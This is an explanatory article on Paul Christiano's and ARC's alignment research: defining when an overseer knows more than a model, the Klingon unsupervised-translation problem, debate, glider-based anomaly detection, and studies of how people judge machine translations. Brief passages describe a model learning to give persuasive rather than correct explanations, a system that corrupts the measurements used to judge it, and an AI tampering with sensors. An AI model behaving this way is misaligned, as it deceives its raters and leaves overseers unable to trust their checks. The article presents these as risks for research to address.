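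The definition needs a way to determine what the overseer and the computation each believe. One can ask the overseer. Christiano allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the computation based on its behaviour. If a chess program's moves make sense assuming that it is trying to win and puts a certain value on a pawn, that value counts as one of its beliefs. Similarly, one could say that a translation model that writes *sestry* believes the nurses are women.

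The next step compares the two sets of beliefs from the standpoint of an outside observer. In simplified form, the overseer is better informed if, for any unknown quantity *X*,

E[*X* | the overseer estimates *x* and the computation estimates *y*] = *x*

where E is the observer's expectation. Suppose the overseer puts the probability that the nurses are women at 30%, and the translation model's behaviour implies 95%. An observer who hears both figures should still say 30%. If the second figure moves the observer to 50%, the observer thinks that the model has picked up something the overseer missed. The result depends on who the observer is. Google's engineers might regard an overseer as universal while a user who knows something they don't disagrees.

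An overseer can't meet this standard by ignoring methods it doesn't understand. Suppose a program searches for a rule, or heuristic, that labels thousands of pictures correctly. The rule's success is evidence that the features it responds to are really there, such as a curve typical of dogs, even if nobody knows why it works. Christiano concludes that the overseer must be able to "understand everything that those heuristics imply about the domain".

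This is easiest if the rule works by deduction. The overseer can follow the steps, see that the premises keep leading to correct answers, and conclude that they are probably true. Christiano's hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers under constraints and reading the forecast from one corner. The rest of the grid may contain accurate information about the world, but the rows aren't labelled with the facts they stand for. The overseer would have to try different ways of matching rows to facts until one explained both the constraints and the accurate forecasts. Christiano thinks a careful overseer could do this, but he calls his argument speculative. He doesn't expect every good way of reasoning to have an understandable argument in its favour, and he is most worried about opaque computations that "just work".

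Neural translators are computations of this kind, and probes can match their activations only with categories that people already have.

One reader objected that behaviour alone does not determine what a system believes, since different beliefs can produce the same behaviour in a system that isn't perfectly rational. A model that writes *sestry* might have inferred that the nurses are women, or only learned that this is the usual word. The definition doesn't require choosing between these interpretations, because the overseer must do at least as well as the computation under every reasonable one. But Christiano has no precise test for which interpretations are reasonable, and he considers this the least formal part of the definition.

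### Klingon without a dictionary

Christiano returned to translation with a hypothetical case in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020). Developers have plenty of text in English and in Klingon, an alien language, but no translations between them and nobody who speaks both. They train a language model on all of it, and the model becomes fluent in both languages, so it should have much of the knowledge it needs to translate. The problem is to train it to use that knowledge as well as it can. Some Klingon words will have no English equivalent, so a good answer might be that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog.

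Developers usually make models more helpful through human feedback, in which people compare two answers and training rewards the one they prefer. Here, people would compare two English explanations of a sentence they can't read. They could tell which explanation was better written or sounded more plausible, so the model would learn to write explanations that people prefer for those reasons, whether or not they were correct.

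In debate, another proposed method, two models argue for different answers and a person judges. Suppose one claims that the Klingon word *qapla* means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The judge could check a single decisive fact, but the evidence may instead be many passages that each slightly favour one meaning. If 200 independent passages are each 5% more probable if the word means "great success", together they multiply the odds in favour of that meaning by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The ten passages a judge might have time to read would multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

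To interpret a passage, the debaters would also have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as disputed. And a model may not be able to cite the passages. Christiano points out that someone who can translate between Spanish and English doesn't remember all the texts that taught them what a word means.

Christiano expects this situation to become common. A model might predict that a business plan will make a lot of money without giving reasons that people can check. Users who ignore such advice may fall behind their competitors, while those who follow it can oversee the model only by its consequences. He considers this dangerous because people can't measure everything they care about, and a system judged by measurements tends to corrupt them.

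Christiano had what he called a "vague hope" that a second model, the helper, could explain Klingon to a person who then tries to predict the next word of Klingon texts. Better explanations should lead to better predictions, so developers could reward the helper without knowing any Klingon. However, the helper could also improve predictions without explaining anything. A reader gave the example of a list of fruit in which the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could explain what the text is about, or it could simply tell the person the next word. Christiano had himself warned that without a good prior, meaning a standard for which helpers are plausible in the first place, the helper might be just another copy of the model.

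Other readers suggested alternatives. In one, each debater writes a complete Klingon dictionary, and the judge decides which makes better sense of a randomly chosen passage. This would deal with the many weak clues, since a dictionary has to work for every passage. Christiano thought that with some changes it would amount to his own proposal, which he thought might work passably for translation, where it may be enough to assume that a helper should mostly explain what words mean.

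Another suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence stating what researchers had concluded a Klingon phrase meant after analysing it. Christiano replied that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, so it would not help people find out more than they already could.

### An explanation as the reason for a correlation

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has tried to define explanation precisely enough for a program to use the definition. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

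In a thought experiment, scientists who know nothing about these rules see only the readings of two sensors, A and B. Each sensor fires when the cell at its position is alive. The sensors are 25 squares apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to get from A to B. Each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would fire exactly 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists observe this pattern on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They suspect something is travelling from A to B, and they train a model that predicts the readings well. They don't know that the model works by filling a grid at random and simulating the game.

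ARC looks for an argument about the model's inner workings that predicts the correlation. The simplest argument treats all cells as independent. If 10% are alive at the start, it predicts about 5% after one step and 0.75% after two, but no connection between the sensors. A better argument adds that a glider starts at about 0.004% of positions, that its path will probably be clear, and that it will then set off A and, 100 steps later, B:

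| Argument | How often B fires 100 steps after A |
|---|---|
| All cells are independent | 0.0001% |
| Gliders sometimes travel from A to B | about 0.004% |
| Observed | 0.01% |

The second estimate is still too low, partly because it leaves out gliders that form later. But it accounts for much of the correlation, and it can be applied to single cases. When B fires 100 steps after A, a program can check whether the simulation contained a glider with a clear path. If there was no such glider, the sensors fired for another reason, such as coincidence. In a real system, the reason might be that an AI had tampered with the sensors.

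Something similar would help a person who relies on a translation. If a program could identify why *hear* goes with *bravo* in Hansard, it could warn the user when *bravo* turned up in a letter about a patient. But the glider example works only because the model simulates the whole grid, gliders included. The IBM table contains nothing about shouting, so no search of the table could find the reason for the pairing.

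ARC also notes that if a machine inside the grid produced gliders, the method might flag them as anomalies because they did not arise in the usual way, although the scientists would want to count them as gliders. Another problem is that any explanation can be divided into the cases with some rare feature and the cases without it. Leaving out the rare cases hardly changes how much of the correlation the explanation covers. Since every new case has some rare feature, a program that considered all such explanations could flag every new case. ARC hoped to rule this out but had not settled on how.

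Surprisingly, the idea also implies that an atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as a strawberry, because its colour, seeds and flavour occur together for a different reason than in other strawberries. ARC defends this result in its post.

In a more recent personal overview, a researcher at ARC writes that this way of detecting anomalies is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The group now mainly tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its parameters, without assuming that untested cases resemble the tested ones. It works on the principle that any behaviour too surprising to be a coincidence has a structural reason. The researcher says the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such a reason and using it.

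### Translating without paired text

Real languages allow a partial test of the Klingon problem, because researchers can withhold all translations during training and use them afterwards to check the results. Guillaume Lample and colleagues did this in 2018 with English and French. Their program first built a rough dictionary by matching the arrangement of English word vectors to that of French ones. It translated English sentences into poor French, learned to turn the poor French back into the original English, and did the same in the other direction. Each round produced better training material for the next. The first system scored 15.1 BLEU on a standard test, and an improved version reached 28.1 the same year.

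These methods depend on the two languages, and the two collections of text, being fairly similar. Klingon might be a hard case because its speakers would presumably write about different things. In 2020, Yunsu Kim, Miguel Graça and Hermann Ney compared these methods with systems trained on 50,000 sentence pairs, a small number for the field. The systems trained on sentence pairs did better in all ten translation tasks.

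Translating back and forth also cannot detect a consistent mistake. If a system always exchanges the French words for "friend" and "enemy", the return trip exchanges them again, and the English comes out perfect. The French text would still show the mistake, because it would contain phrases such as "best enemy" that are rare in ordinary French writing. A reader of Christiano's post proposed using this kind of evidence by training a translator to write Klingon to which a model of Klingon assigns a high probability. In 2023 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of translation without paired text. In the simplified languages they analysed, errors become rarer as the languages become more complex and as their speakers have more in common. The meaning of *qapla* would still be hard to determine, because "great success" and "minor success" both make sense in most sentences.

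Steering a language model's translation heads would not solve the problem either, because researchers found those heads using correct translations, which nobody has for Klingon. Heads found for French might also work for Klingon, but nobody could check the result. Even a correct translation would not come with reasons. The reader who proposed the method that uses unsurprising Klingon said it did not answer Christiano's question of how to train a system to explain itself.

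### People who cannot read the translation

Many users of machine translation are already in the position of the judge who knows no Klingon. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), cite estimates that more than a billion people use it and that 99.97% of them are not professional translators. In a survey of 2,520 public service workers in the United Kingdom, a third had used it at work, mostly in health and social care, and few had any training in it.

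People who can't check a translation's meaning judge it by what they can see. According to research reviewed by Carpuat and colleagues, awkward wording lowers users' trust more than a wrong meaning does, although acting on a wrong meaning can do more harm. People also judge the same translation differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine produced it.

Professional training in another field does not necessarily help people judge machine translation. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a survey in which Polish legal practitioners highly trusted general-purpose machine translation but were largely unaware of its risks. A 2023 report from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs recommended automatic interpreting in court proceedings, based on claims that the paper calls unsubstantiated.

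Users also draw conclusions from tests that don't resemble ordinary use. When the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu introduced a translation feature, people tried it on coded messages and strings of symbols. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the feature's success with these may have led them to expect equally good translations of everyday language. ARC's researchers refuse to make this kind of inference about neural networks, but most users have little other evidence to rely on.

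Surveys of trust can't show whether people rely on the right translations. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) has participants rate their trust in a system from 0 to 10, separately for simple situations and for busy ones that depend on context. Someone might reasonably give a high rating to a system that is right nine times out of ten, but the rating would not show whether that person can recognize the wrong translation.

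*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested this ability more directly. The 73 participants spoke only English. Each looked at 20 examples and decided whether a Spanish translation was good enough to share safely with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. The researchers compared four kinds of help:

| Help | What it provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Marks on the parts that seem to be wrong | No significant improvement |
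| Explanation | A language model's written assessment of the translation | Better decisions |
| Back-translation | The Spanish translated back into English | Better decisions, and more appropriate reliance than with highlights |
| Question table | Questions and answers for comparing the original with the translation | Better decisions, with larger gains than from highlights or explanations |

The question table worked better than the written explanations. It lets people compare two versions of the content in a language they know, but it doesn't show why the system produced those words or whether the translation is good. So people can rely on translations more sensibly without knowing the reasons for them, at least when deciding whether to share a particular text.

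An earlier experiment reviewed by Carpuat and colleagues found that back-translation made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations. This doesn't contradict the later, more favourable result, because the earlier study measured the quality of the text people produced, while the later one measured whether they could tell which translations to share.

None of these aids would reliably catch the mistake with the Czech nurses. The word *sestry* translates back into English as "nurses", so a back-translation of the sentence about the men's world record would look perfect. Some users compare the output of several programs, but here three well-known ones made the same mistake. Asking whether the nurses are men or women could reveal the mistake, but only if someone thought to ask and the answer came from the Czech text itself.
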